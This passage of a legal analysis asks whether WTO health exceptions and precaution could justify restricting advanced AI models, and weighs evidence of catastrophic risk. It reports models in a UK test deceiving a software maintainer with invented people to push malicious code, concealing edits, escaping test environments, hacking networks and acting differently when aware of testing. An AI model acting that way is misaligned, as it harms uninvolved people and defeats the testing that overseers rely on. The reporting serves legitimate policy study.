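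*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025), a law review article on whether states must regulate AI, collects rulings for and against treating precaution as a principle of general or customary international law. WTO tribunals have been reluctant to recognise it as one. In the first hormones case, the Appellate Body said that the principle, at least outside environmental law, "still awaits authoritative formulation". The *EC–Biotech* panel said in 2006 that the debate was continuing and that no international court or tribunal had yet recognised the principle in an authoritative decision.

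Courts outside the WTO have since gone further. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea described "a trend towards making" the precautionary approach "part of customary international law". In the same advisory opinion, it said that a state sponsoring a company to mine the deep seabed fails in its duty of care if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". In May 2024, the full tribunal said in an advisory opinion on greenhouse gases and the sea that states must apply the precautionary approach when scientific certainty is lacking. The International Court of Justice also treated precaution as a guide to interpreting states' obligations in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

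The principle is moving towards custom but is not yet custom, and all of these opinions concern the environment. Scholars disagree about whether it applies more widely. Druzin and colleagues cite Sands and co-authors, who see broad support for it across many subjects, and Trouwborst, who argued in 2007 that in general international law it applies only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution was always partly about people. The Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns, and treaties on chemicals and biotechnology apply precaution to human health. Extending the principle to AI is therefore arguable, but these sources include no ruling that does so.

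The 2024 opinion may be the most useful of these authorities to a respondent, because the tribunal was deciding which measures against marine pollution are "necessary", and the health exceptions depend on the same word. A respondent could argue that if a measure can be necessary to protect the sea before there is certainty, a measure can also be necessary to protect human life before there is certainty. The complainant would reply that the word defines what a state must do under the law of the sea, whereas in trade law it limits what a state may do to the detriment of other states. That distinction is fair, but it does not explain why the standard of evidence should be stricter for a government that wants to act than for one that does not.

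### A duty to regulate AI

Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution is a general principle of international law, not only a guide to interpretation, and that, combined with the right to life, it obliges states to regulate the risk that AI causes human extinction. They distinguish risks that scientists agree on, risks whose likelihood is unclear and threats whose existence scientists dispute, and they put extinction by AI in the third group. They consider precaution most valuable for that group, because by the time anyone has conclusive proof it may be too late to respond. The small island states' representative made the same argument to climate negotiators ("The proof, we fear, will kill us") in 1991, when the science of climate change was less settled.

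The duty comes from existing case law. The seabed chamber required care against plausible risks, and the European Court of Human Rights relied on the precautionary principle when it held that Romania had violated the right to private and family life by failing to evaluate an industrial hazard seriously. Druzin and colleagues see no reason why a state should owe less care when a risk could kill everyone than it owes over a mine or a factory. They add that the right to life is customary law, so it binds states whatever treaties they have signed.

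That last point could help in a WTO dispute. Gola argues that panels should read the GATS health exception in light of the right to health, and the same method would work for the right to life. A customary right would also meet the *EC–Biotech* panel's requirement that such rules apply to every WTO member. But the right to life would mainly show that the government's aim is important, and the Appellate Body already ranks the preservation of life as high as it can. It would not show that the danger is real, and a duty to regulate would not determine which law a state should pass. A complainant could accept the whole argument and still say that the respondent should have met its duty with compulsory testing, which restricts trade less than a ban.

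### Precaution as a shield

Druzin and colleagues' weaker claim, which is more relevant to trade, is that even if precaution does not oblige states to act, it can justify restrictions and so help to shield them from claims under economic law. They quote the passages on divergent opinion from *EC–Asbestos* and the first hormones case. They also cite the EU's Court of Justice, which has let governments restrict the free movement of goods when studies are too inconclusive to establish the existence or extent of a risk, provided the restrictions are objective and do not discriminate.

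The EU judgments carry over poorly to WTO law because the EU's courts built on a treaty that mentions the precautionary principle, though only in connection with the environment. The WTO's health exceptions contain nothing comparable to the "clear textual directive" that the Appellate Body looked for in the first hormones case. Druzin and colleagues accept that precaution does not release states from their trade obligations.

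The WTO passages are better authority, but they do not depend on the precautionary principle. In *EC–Asbestos*, the Appellate Body allowed governments to rely on respected minority scientific opinion and did not cite precaution as a reason. A respondent can therefore use that rule whether or not precaution is customary law, but not as proof that the WTO has accepted precaution as a justification in its own right. The EC asked for roughly that in the first hormones case and lost.

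Druzin and colleagues also think it logical to make AI developers prove that their products are safe, since developers know most about them, but they concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to infer such a reversal from a precautionary approach in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills. A government could still pass a licensing law that required developers to show that a model was safe before it was approved. But if another WTO member challenged the law, the government itself would have to prove to the panel that the licensing rule was necessary.

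Parts of the article's case for the danger would also be vulnerable to the exclusion of theoretical uncertainty. The authors write that an intelligence explosion, in which an AI system improves itself faster and faster, "cannot be prudently ruled out", and that there is no guarantee that people could switch off a system that had escaped control. A panel that followed the hormones rulings would reply that nobody can ever rule such things out. The article's case is stronger where it describes how the harm might come about, for example through a system that resists being switched off because that would prevent it from completing its task. Researchers can investigate such a mechanism, and a respondent could cite their findings.

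The seabed chamber's "plausible indications" are close to the Appellate Body's ascertainable risk, since both require a reason to suspect harm but not proof of it. A respondent with such indications could ask the panel to read "necessary" with precaution in mind, particularly when deciding whether an unproven alternative, such as a new safety test, would protect people as well as a ban. It would be seeking the benefit of the doubt on one disputed point, a more modest request than the EC made over beef.

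## Evidence of catastrophic AI risk, tested against the legal standard

A government asking a WTO panel to resolve scientific uncertainty in its favor would still have to submit evidence. By December 2026 it would have plenty to cite, including AI models' attacks on real computer systems, test scores, a laboratory trial, expert surveys, and arguments about AI systems that nobody has built. Very little of it concerns deaths. A panel that followed the hormones rulings would ask whether each item identified a harm that could occur, connected that harm to the models the law restricts, and came from a qualified source.

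### What a model did during a British test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides the best-documented case of a model misbehaving. In July 2026, it was comparing two simulated computer networks by setting AI models a hacking challenge on each. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, a model went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Mythos 5, made by the American company Anthropic, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

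In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project unrelated to the test. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within about an hour. Its investigation found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, but AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In some runs, AISI had also worded the instructions wrongly, so the task seemed impossible within the rules. Mythos 5 sometimes behaved the same way when the instructions were right. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. This rate comes from one hard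 and partly broken task, and AISI does not claim to know how often models would act like this elsewhere.

A complainant would probably argue that the model thought the whole test was a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined that explanation by replaying the test in a closed environment. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. AISI (2026) reported in October that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.

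*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that newer Anthropic models began the attack far less often in replays. But in September AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The evidence therefore supports neither a complainant's claim that developers have fixed the problem nor a respondent's claim that it grows with every generation.

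It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement is real. Anthropic audits its models partly by reading their internal activity. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, released in November, 43 per cent of the transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice the model made, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company said little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. A panel would have no reason to rely on an online commentator, but the respondent could file the company's own figures. These would support an argument that good test results are weak evidence of safety, but would not prove any danger.

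### How rare such incidents are

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reported that Claude models had also gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found these incidents by searching its own records.

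Anthropic later found a fourth case and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. According to its report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which a Claude model then reviewed. Anthropic found no further incidents of similar severity. In all four known cases, the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet.

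A complainant could cite the figure of four in 481 million transcripts, but most of those transcripts gave the model no opportunity to attack anybody, so the figure doesn't measure how a model behaves when it has one. The nine runs out of 43 come closer to measuring that, for one model and one task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, would be more useful to the complainant. It tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, and confirmed no instance of sabotage, though two of the Claude models tested were already a generation old by late 2026.

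These sources would satisfy almost any test of qualification. AISI is a government body, and the companies were publishing facts that embarrassed them. If Britain were the respondent, the complainant could question AISI's independence, but Canada or Japan could file its work without that problem. The sources establish that a model can deceive and attack strangers in pursuit of a task. But nobody died or fell ill, and the health exceptions cover threats to life and health rather than to software projects.

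### Breaking into a secure network

AISI's December 2026 results measure what models can do when their operators want them to attack. In April, an earlier Anthropic model had become the first to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a route into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two models broke in every time they completed a run, with no human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, before an unrelated technical fault cut its twelfth run short.

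The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The same article stresses that the test was limited because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models a head start. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still responded to the result by telling organisations to reassess their defences now.

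Irregular, a commercial evaluator, found a smaller jump. In its tests on real software and hardware, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the challenges graded "hard", against 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top grade. A panel that read these results alongside the AISI result would be less likely to conclude that no network was safe any longer.

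The complainant's main objection would be that AISI tested a model with its safeguards off, while the version sold to the public has them on. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for cyber assistance in the company's own tests of attempts to get round its rules, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves roughly one request in twelve, and an attacker can ask more than once. The respondent could also point to models whose weights anyone can download, since whoever runs such a model can remove its safeguards. AISI found that two recent downloadable models matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. What a closed model can do with its safeguards off is therefore a fair guide to what anyone may soon be able to do with a downloadable one. The hormones rulings support this reply, because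 they treat real-world misuse as part of the risk.

Zero Energy is good evidence of specificity, since the same test separated two models from a third. It is weaker evidence of harm to health. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay (2023), in *Hacked to Pieces?*, estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. A government could use that study to connect break-ins with deaths, but to show deaths on a very large scale it would need research on larger attacks, such as ones that disable a region's electricity for weeks.

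### Help with biological weapons

Biological misuse has the most direct route to mass death, because a pathogen that spreads can kill people who have no contact with the technology. The cause is also easy to state. A model might give an untrained person practical help otherwise available only from an experienced scientist.

Researchers can test experimentally whether models do this. Scholefield and colleagues summarise Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology may still be unable to get a novice through the laboratory work. Righetti suggested a randomised trial with non-experts as an example of evidence that would persuade policymakers.

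*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks resembling the steps of producing a virus. Half could use AI models and half only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and a pooled estimate put its success rate at about 1.4 times the other group's, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have done anything from lowering a novice's chances of success by about a quarter to more than doubling them.

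A complainant would surely submit that trial as evidence, because it is the right kind of study and found no significant effect. The respondent would answer that the trial is out of date, since its participants worked in the summer of 2025 with models that are now several generations old. A null result from 2025 cannot show whether a model released in November 2026 is safe or dangerous.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, for the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic, deliberate or accidental, that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that AI models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test, which leading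 models turned out to have done already. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if orders for synthetic DNA were also screened and models had strong safeguards. These estimates are still opinions, but the question specifies a harm, a cause and a condition, which makes it far more useful to a panel than a general question about AI and humanity. The 0.4 per cent estimate would help the complainant, who could propose those safeguards in place of a ban.

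In its latest published work on biology, from October 2026, AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of downloadable protein models was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. AISI also tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the originals will achieve less. Specialised biological models are usually much smaller than general-purpose ones, so a compute limit set at 10^26 operations would probably leave them on the market.

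### The international assessment

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest AI equivalent of the institutional reviews France relied on in *EC–Asbestos*. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chairs it, and more than 30 countries take part. As Scholefield and colleagues note, the first full edition, in January 2025, recorded that some experts thought a loss of human control could end in the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity", while others disagreed about how likely or how close this was. It also listed abilities that this outcome would require, including deception, recognising when it is being tested, cyberattack and copying itself.

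The second edition, published in February 2026, judged that current systems lacked the abilities to escape control but were improving in relevant respects. A complainant would quote the first part of that judgment. The respondent would point out that the edition appeared five months before the July incidents and ten months before the Zero Energy results, and that systems have since shown several of the abilities on the 2025 list in tests.

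The 2026 edition records that several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. "Could not rule out" is very close to how the Appellate Body described theoretical uncertainty, so if a statute quoted the phrase, the complainant could argue that the risk was only theoretical. The test results themselves would be much better evidence.

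The *International AI Safety Report* would be useful to a panel mainly because it treats experts who worry about catastrophic risk as participants in a scientific debate. That would be strong evidence that their opinion is "qualified and respected", even if most experts disagree with it. It would not show that the opinion is right or that it supports any particular law.

### What experts say when someone asks them

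The best-known survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024), is already dated. It covered 2,778 researchers in 2023. They put the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16 per cent. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

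The same survey also asked about extinction caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10 per cent. This is higher than the median for extinction from AI overall, which is inconsistent because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. A complainant could use little more than those two figures to argue that researchers do not have stable estimates to report.

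Older figures are also sometimes cited carelessly. Druzin and colleagues write that over a third of researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, and that "these respondents" put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or higher. But their footnotes cite two separate surveys with different respondents. If a government repeated the claim in its submission, the complainant would probably find the mistake.

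*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is a newer survey, and more useful because it examines the reasons for the disagreement. Of 111 AI experts, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the central argument for why an AI system might resist control, and the least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. The respondent could argue that many sceptics had not considered the arguments for catastrophic risk. The complainant could answer that people who study an idea for years often believed it before they started. The sample is small, so neither side should rely heavily on the survey.

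A survey collects opinions about a risk without investigating the risk itself, so every median in this group is open to the objection that defeated Dr Lucier's estimate in the hormones dispute. The questions are also about AI in general, not about models above a given number of operations or a class of system that a legislator could define.

### From misbehaviour to mass death

Instrumental convergence is the argument that an AI system pursuing almost any goal will do better if nobody switches it off and if it has more money, computing power and access. A system that plans well enough might therefore try to avoid shutdown and gain these resources, even though its developers never asked it to, and might treat people who try to stop it as obstacles. If it were also more capable than those people, they might fail to stop it.

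Each step in that story is a separate claim, and the evidence is very uneven.

| Step | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A model pursues a task by means its operators did not allow | Observed several times, including in AISI's July test |
| It does so in ordinary use, with safeguards on | AISI saw no clear indication of this |
| It can break into secure systems without help | Shown in simulations with no defenders, and in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face |
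| It keeps going when people try to stop it | Mythos 5 persisted against one maintainer, but AISI ended its runs within about an hour |
| It obtains the means to kill on a very large scale | Indirect: the biological tests measure help given to people |
| It uses them | None; this step rests on theory |

The July incident supports the first half of the argument better than the second. AISI concluded that Mythos 5 acted as it did to complete its task. When someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless, which is the sort of behaviour the theory predicts. One run also left public notes offering to collaborate with other models on the same challenge, and later runs found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. But no model in that test tried to break out of its closed environment or attack AISI's own systems, though a system intent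 on staying switched on would have had good reason to try both.

A respondent could ask a panel to accept the chain as an assessment of a possible harm, but the hormones rulings require some indication that the harm could occur. The first and third steps meet that requirement, while the last two are supported only by an argument about systems that plan better than anything on the market. Researchers can't test those two steps on a superintelligence until someone builds one, whereas the EC's scientists could test their hormone on laboratory animals.

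### The case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor criticise three ways of estimating the probability of human extinction by AI. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but no earlier event is similar enough to count. The second is to calculate the probability from a theory, as astronomers use physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid impact, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. The third is personal judgement, which they think is no better than a guess, even when it is expressed as a percentage.

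Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the skill of forecasters with good records on elections and wars carries over to catastrophic AI risk, because those records come from events that happen fairly often. The usual scoring rules barely penalize mistakes about very rare events. If the true chance of a disaster is one in a million and a forecaster says 1 per cent, a standard score based on squared error adds a penalty of only 0.0001 when the disaster does not happen, which is negligible beside the errors on ordinary questions. In a 2022 tournament, the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap between the two groups.

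Breaking the problem into steps does not make the estimate reliable. If a catastrophe requires five uncertain steps, giving each an 80 per cent chance produces an overall estimate of 33 per cent, while giving each a 40 per cent chance produces 1 per cent. Someone could defend either input but could not prove it.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones, and should not impose costly restrictions based on these estimates. In a WTO case, this conclusion would support the complainant's preference for testing and supervision over a ban.

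This criticism of the percentages seems right, but it damages a legal defence less than it might appear to, because a risk assessment need not contain a number. A respondent could accept the criticism and submit no probabilities. The criticism also applies much less to biological misuse and cyberattack, where researchers can run trials, and an unreliable estimate is no reason to assume that the true probability is small. It is still a serious objection to the extinction argument, because a respondent that gives up the numbers has to rely on the proposed mechanism for extinction, and there is no evidence for the last steps of that mechanism.

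In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI is transformative and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. But they think the pace at which people and organisations change will determine when its effects arrive. They take seriously the idea that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume this will end in superintelligence. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They consider society's resilience to shocks the most neglected defence.

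A complainant could build a good case on this. If AI's effects arrive only as fast as institutions change, governments will have time to watch and respond, and the danger is not "imminent". If open-ended tasks remain hard, success in a hacking simulation is weak evidence that an AI system could outmanoeuvre all of humanity, which is an extremely open-ended task.

The reply is strongest on misuse. A criminal can start using a new tool without the years of reorganisation that a company may need. Breaking into a network is also a task with a checkable answer, so the gap that the three authors describe would still leave AI strong at it. AISI's simulations went from a weakly defended network to a hardened one between April and December. The reply is weaker on loss of control, because the respondent would have to explain how a system that succeeds at checkable tasks could go on to defeat people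 who are resisting it.

### How far each danger gets

Biological misuse is probably the danger a panel would most readily accept as ascertainable. The lethal harm and its cause are identified, and qualified people have examined the danger in studies that could have come out differently. The evidence that current models greatly increase the danger is mixed, but that would not necessarily defeat the defence under the limited review set out in the 2008 hormones ruling. Because the respondent bears the burden of proof, it would still want results on the current models before relying on this danger too confidently.

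The risk of cyberattack is just as ascertainable, and the evidence about named models is better, but the link to health is a weak point. A panel could readily accept that AI-assisted attacks on hospitals might kill patients. That would support a measure aimed at preventing dozens or hundreds of deaths, and a complainant would ask why that danger required banning a whole class of general-purpose models.

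The evidence for loss of control is part observation and part theory. Testers have seen models deceive people and exceed their instructions, and a government could describe that tendency as an ascertainable source of harm. The risk that it leads to human extinction is still much closer to theoretical uncertainty, because the later steps depend on reasoning about systems that do not exist. That risk still has more support than the doubt that attaches to everything, since the theory predicted some of what testers have since seen. A generous panel might accept this as the "indication" the hormones rulings require, but a respondent should not rely on getting such a panel.

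General evidence about AI would very likely fail the legal standard, as the general studies of hormones and cancer did, because a trade measure restricts particular products. The open letters, the survey medians and the broader passages of the *International AI Safety Report* all concern the technology as a whole. For a model ban, whether the evidence is specific enough depends on how the ban defines the models it covers. Evidence about Mythos 5 would count as evidence about superintelligence only if the government first argued that Mythos 5 qualifies. The American superintelligence bill's second category, systems with "precursor characteristics" such as the ability to deceive humans, would be easier to defend because AISI has documented that ability in an existing model.

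The compute limit fits the evidence least well. Scholefield and colleagues describe training compute as an "initial filter", because abilities tend to rise with it and officials can measure it. But this relationship is only an observed pattern, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. The July and December tests compared models by name, not by size. If Mythos 5 turned out to have needed fewer than 10^26 operations, the respondent's best evidence of misbehaviour would concern a model that its own law still allowed to be sold. To avoid that, the government would need the training figures for each model tested, and in most cases it would have to get them from the developers it was trying to restrict.

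## Small probabilities, very large harms and the chosen level of protection

Suppose a panel accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe, but its experts think the chance is very small. The respondent would want to argue that the number of people who could die makes up for the low probability. No WTO tribunal has ruled on that argument. Tribunals let each government decide how much risk its population should bear, then check whether it decided clearly and acted accordingly.

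### Zero risk and the salmon ban

Australia prohibited imports of fresh, chilled and frozen salmon to keep fish diseases out of its waters, and Canada complained. The panel in *Australia–Salmon* said that a risk assessment could not start from "zero risk", because most imports carry some risk, however remote, and every import ban would then pass. The European Communities worried that people would read this as forbidding governments to aim for zero risk.

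The WTO Appellate Body explained in its 1998 report (para. 125) that assessing a risk and deciding how much of it to accept are separate steps. Theoretical uncertainty does not count as a risk in the assessment, but a government may still set its level of protection at zero risk.

*EC–Asbestos* later confirmed that governments also choose their own level of protection under the GATT health exception. A respondent could therefore concede that an AI catastrophe is improbable and still refuse to accept the risk, without having to prove that a chance of one in 10,000 is too high.

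A goal of zero risk suits a broad ban better than a compute limit. If models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations could also help somebody make a pathogen, the complainant would argue that the limit does not achieve zero risk and that this cannot be the government's real goal. France avoided this problem by aiming only to halt the risks of asbestos, so it could still permit less dangerous substitutes. An AI law would likewise be easier to defend if it aimed for zero risk from one named danger.

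### Possibility or likelihood

Australia still had to assess the risk, and it lost on this point. Because its ban was aimed at diseases, it had to evaluate how likely they were to enter or spread, as well as the biological and economic consequences. The Appellate Body held in paragraphs 123 and 124 that, for this kind of risk, it is not enough to find that harm is possible or to make "some" evaluation of its likelihood.

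Australia's 1995 draft report recommended admitting ocean-caught Pacific salmon under certain conditions. The final report of 1996, which covered 24 diseases, recommended keeping the ban. Dr Rodgers, one of the panel's experts, thought the final report gave more weight to unknowns, and that this moved its conclusion from "negligible but acceptable" towards "unacceptable". The Appellate Body said that unknown and uncertain elements do not excuse a government from evaluating likelihood.

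Neither this rule nor the looser one for contaminants in food, which requires an assessment only of potential harm, governs AI, but each side would argue by analogy from the one that favours it. The respondent would compare a model that helps a poisoner to a contaminant. The complainant would compare a model that copies itself between computers to a disease, and ask how likely it is to spread. A careful respondent would prepare to meet the stricter rule. It could write, for example, that an escape is unlikely but more likely than with earlier models, and cite the tests behind that judgment.

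### Saying what the goal is

Australia had the right to choose zero risk, but it described its level of protection as "very conservative", aimed at reducing risk to "very low levels", and expressly not a zero-risk approach. Its ban nevertheless reduced the risk to zero, and the panel inferred from this that zero risk was Australia's goal. The WTO Appellate Body reversed that finding. The level of protection is an objective and the measure is an instrument for reaching it, so a panel may not replace a clearly stated objective with one it infers from the measure.

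This leaves a government free to choose its level of protection, but it also holds the government to the level it states. The Appellate Body noted that a measure stricter than that level requires could breach the SPS Agreement's necessity requirement. It could not decide whether a milder rule, such as admitting only inspected and filleted fish, would have achieved Australia's chosen level, because Australia's report had not properly compared the options.

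A minister introducing a model ban could easily make the same mistake. If the minister told parliament that the ban aimed to make catastrophic AI risk "very low", the complainant could argue that licensed release would achieve that too. The respondent could no longer answer that only a ban brings the risk to zero.

A government does not have to state the goal as a number. But under paragraphs 206 and 207, if it states the goal too vaguely for anyone to test an alternative measure against it, a panel may infer the goal from the measure the government applies. "Safe and trustworthy AI" would probably be too vague. If the law then tolerated a good deal of risk in practice, the panel could infer a much lower goal than the government wanted.

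Australia also lost because it was inconsistent. *The Weakest Link* (Atik, 2004) examines this part of the case. Australia kept out salmon but admitted bait herring and live ornamental fish, which the evidence suggested were at least as risky. The Appellate Body held that two situations are comparable if they involve either a similar disease or similar consequences.

The health exceptions don't separately require a government to treat different hazards consistently, but a complainant could use inconsistent treatment to question the respondent's sincerity. Suppose a government bans an AI model because it might help somebody start a pandemic, yet lets companies ship synthetic DNA without screening the orders. Because the feared harm is the same in both cases, the government would need to explain why it tolerates one danger and not the other, or start screening the orders.

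### Korea's three-part goal

After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Korea banned certain Japanese fish and required extra tests on other Japanese food. Japan proposed that Korea instead test for caesium, one of the radioactive substances released, and reject anything above 100 becquerels per kilogram.

Korea described its level of protection in three parts. Radioactivity in food should stay at the levels found in the ordinary environment, it should be as low as reasonably achievable, and people's exposure should remain below 1 millisievert a year. The panel accepted this description and found that under Japan's milder proposal Koreans would receive less than 1 millisievert a year even if all their food came from Japan. Japan's worst case was 0.94 millisieverts. The panel concluded that the proposal would meet Korea's goal from 2013 onwards.

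The WTO Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding in 2019. A panel that accepts a goal with several parts must test the alternative measure against all of them, and this panel had in effect tested it only against the numerical ceiling. Food can fall below that ceiling and still be more contaminated than is reasonably achievable. The Appellate Body expressed no view on how contaminated the food was, so its ruling concerns the panel's method and does not establish that Japanese fish were dangerous.

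A government limiting AI could copy Korea's design. It might say that the risk of mass death should be no higher than it would be without the most capable models, and as low as reasonably achievable. A complainant proposing compulsory safety tests would then have to address both parts, and could not win by showing only that the remaining risk fell below some figure.

Relying on this too much would be risky. The Appellate Body left open whether "as low as reasonably achievable" can be a level of protection. One expert told the panel that it was a process with no easily discernible end point. The panel also noted that there was no evidence that Korea had used the formula before the dispute. Panels give more weight to a goal that a government set in advance, stated precisely and repeated consistently, so an AI regulator should put its goal in the statute rather than leave its lawyers to define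 it during a dispute.

Korea was also helped because Japan had to prove that its alternative met Korea's goal, whereas a respondent relying on the health exceptions must itself show why an alternative would fall short. A goal with several parts would still give that respondent more grounds for showing this, but gaps in the analysis would hurt it more than they hurt Korea.

### From 371 cancers to 800,000 deaths

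WTO case law has come closest to calculating expected harm, the chance of harm multiplied by the number of people exposed, in a footnote to the first hormones report. There, Dr Lucier's one-in-a-million estimate, applied to 371 million people, gave as many as 371 cancers.

If, purely for illustration, there were a one in 10,000 chance that AI kills all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 800,000, more than 2,000 times the hormones figure. That number is a probability-weighted average of the only two outcomes in this example, in which either everyone dies or nobody does.

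The result depends entirely on the assumed probability, which researchers cannot reliably estimate. Changing it by a factor of 1,000 in each direction gives these figures:

| Assumed chance that everyone dies | Expected deaths worldwide | Expected deaths in a country of 50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 800 million | 5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | 5,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 800 | 5 |

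The top figure is larger than the population of Europe, while the bottom one is less than half the number of deaths in France that the country's medical research institute attributed to asbestos in a single year. A respondent and a complainant could use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions without either making an arithmetic error.

They could also disagree about whose deaths to count. The SPS Agreement defines the level of protection as protection within a government's own territory. The health exceptions do not contain this territorial wording, but a panel might well look first at the respondent's own population, as in the last column.

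For one person, a one in 10,000 chance of death is not extraordinary. Radiation experts commonly estimate a 5 per cent chance of fatal cancer per sievert, so Korea's ceiling of 1 millisievert corresponds to a chance of about one in 20,000 for each year of exposure. The AI example is unusual because everyone would die together, with no survivors to rebuild. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths leaves this out, because a one in 10,000 chance of eight billion deaths gives the same result as the certain loss of 800,000 people.

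### Why no tribunal has adopted the sum

A government may assess a risk in words rather than numbers, and then there is no probability to multiply by the harm. Even with a numerical estimate, the size of the expected harm would not decide a case. The first hormones ruling set no minimum magnitude of risk, and it rejected Dr Lucier's estimate because specific research did not support it, not because the estimate was small.

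A tribunal that relied on expected deaths would also have to decide how many are too many, and that is the government's choice. In paragraph 177 of the hormones report, the WTO Appellate Body described the duty to assess risk as a counterweight to the freedom to choose the level of protection. The limit on a cautious government is therefore the quality of its evidence. Even under the rule for diseases, a government must evaluate both likelihood and consequences but need not multiply them.

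Tribunals attach great importance to human life and allow for prudence where harm may be irreversible. Both would help a respondent government that feared human extinction, but neither clearly becomes stronger as the number of possible deaths grows. *EC–Asbestos* already gave the highest importance to preventing deaths that numbered in the hundreds or low thousands a year, so preventing extinction cannot rank higher. The respondent could argue that the same reasoning should give it more latitude when everyone's life is at stake. That argument seems sensible, but accepting it would make new law.

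### Posner's sums and Sunstein's warning

Richard Posner, an American judge and a leading scholar of law and economics, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that governments neglect disasters that are unlikely but enormous. One of his examples was a particle accelerator in New York State, which a few scientists thought might conceivably produce a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Posner valued human extinction at $600 trillion, which he considered a low figure, and assumed a one in 10 million chance each year that the accelerator would cause it. This gave an expected cost of $60 million a year, which he thought should be counted in any decision about whether to run the machine.

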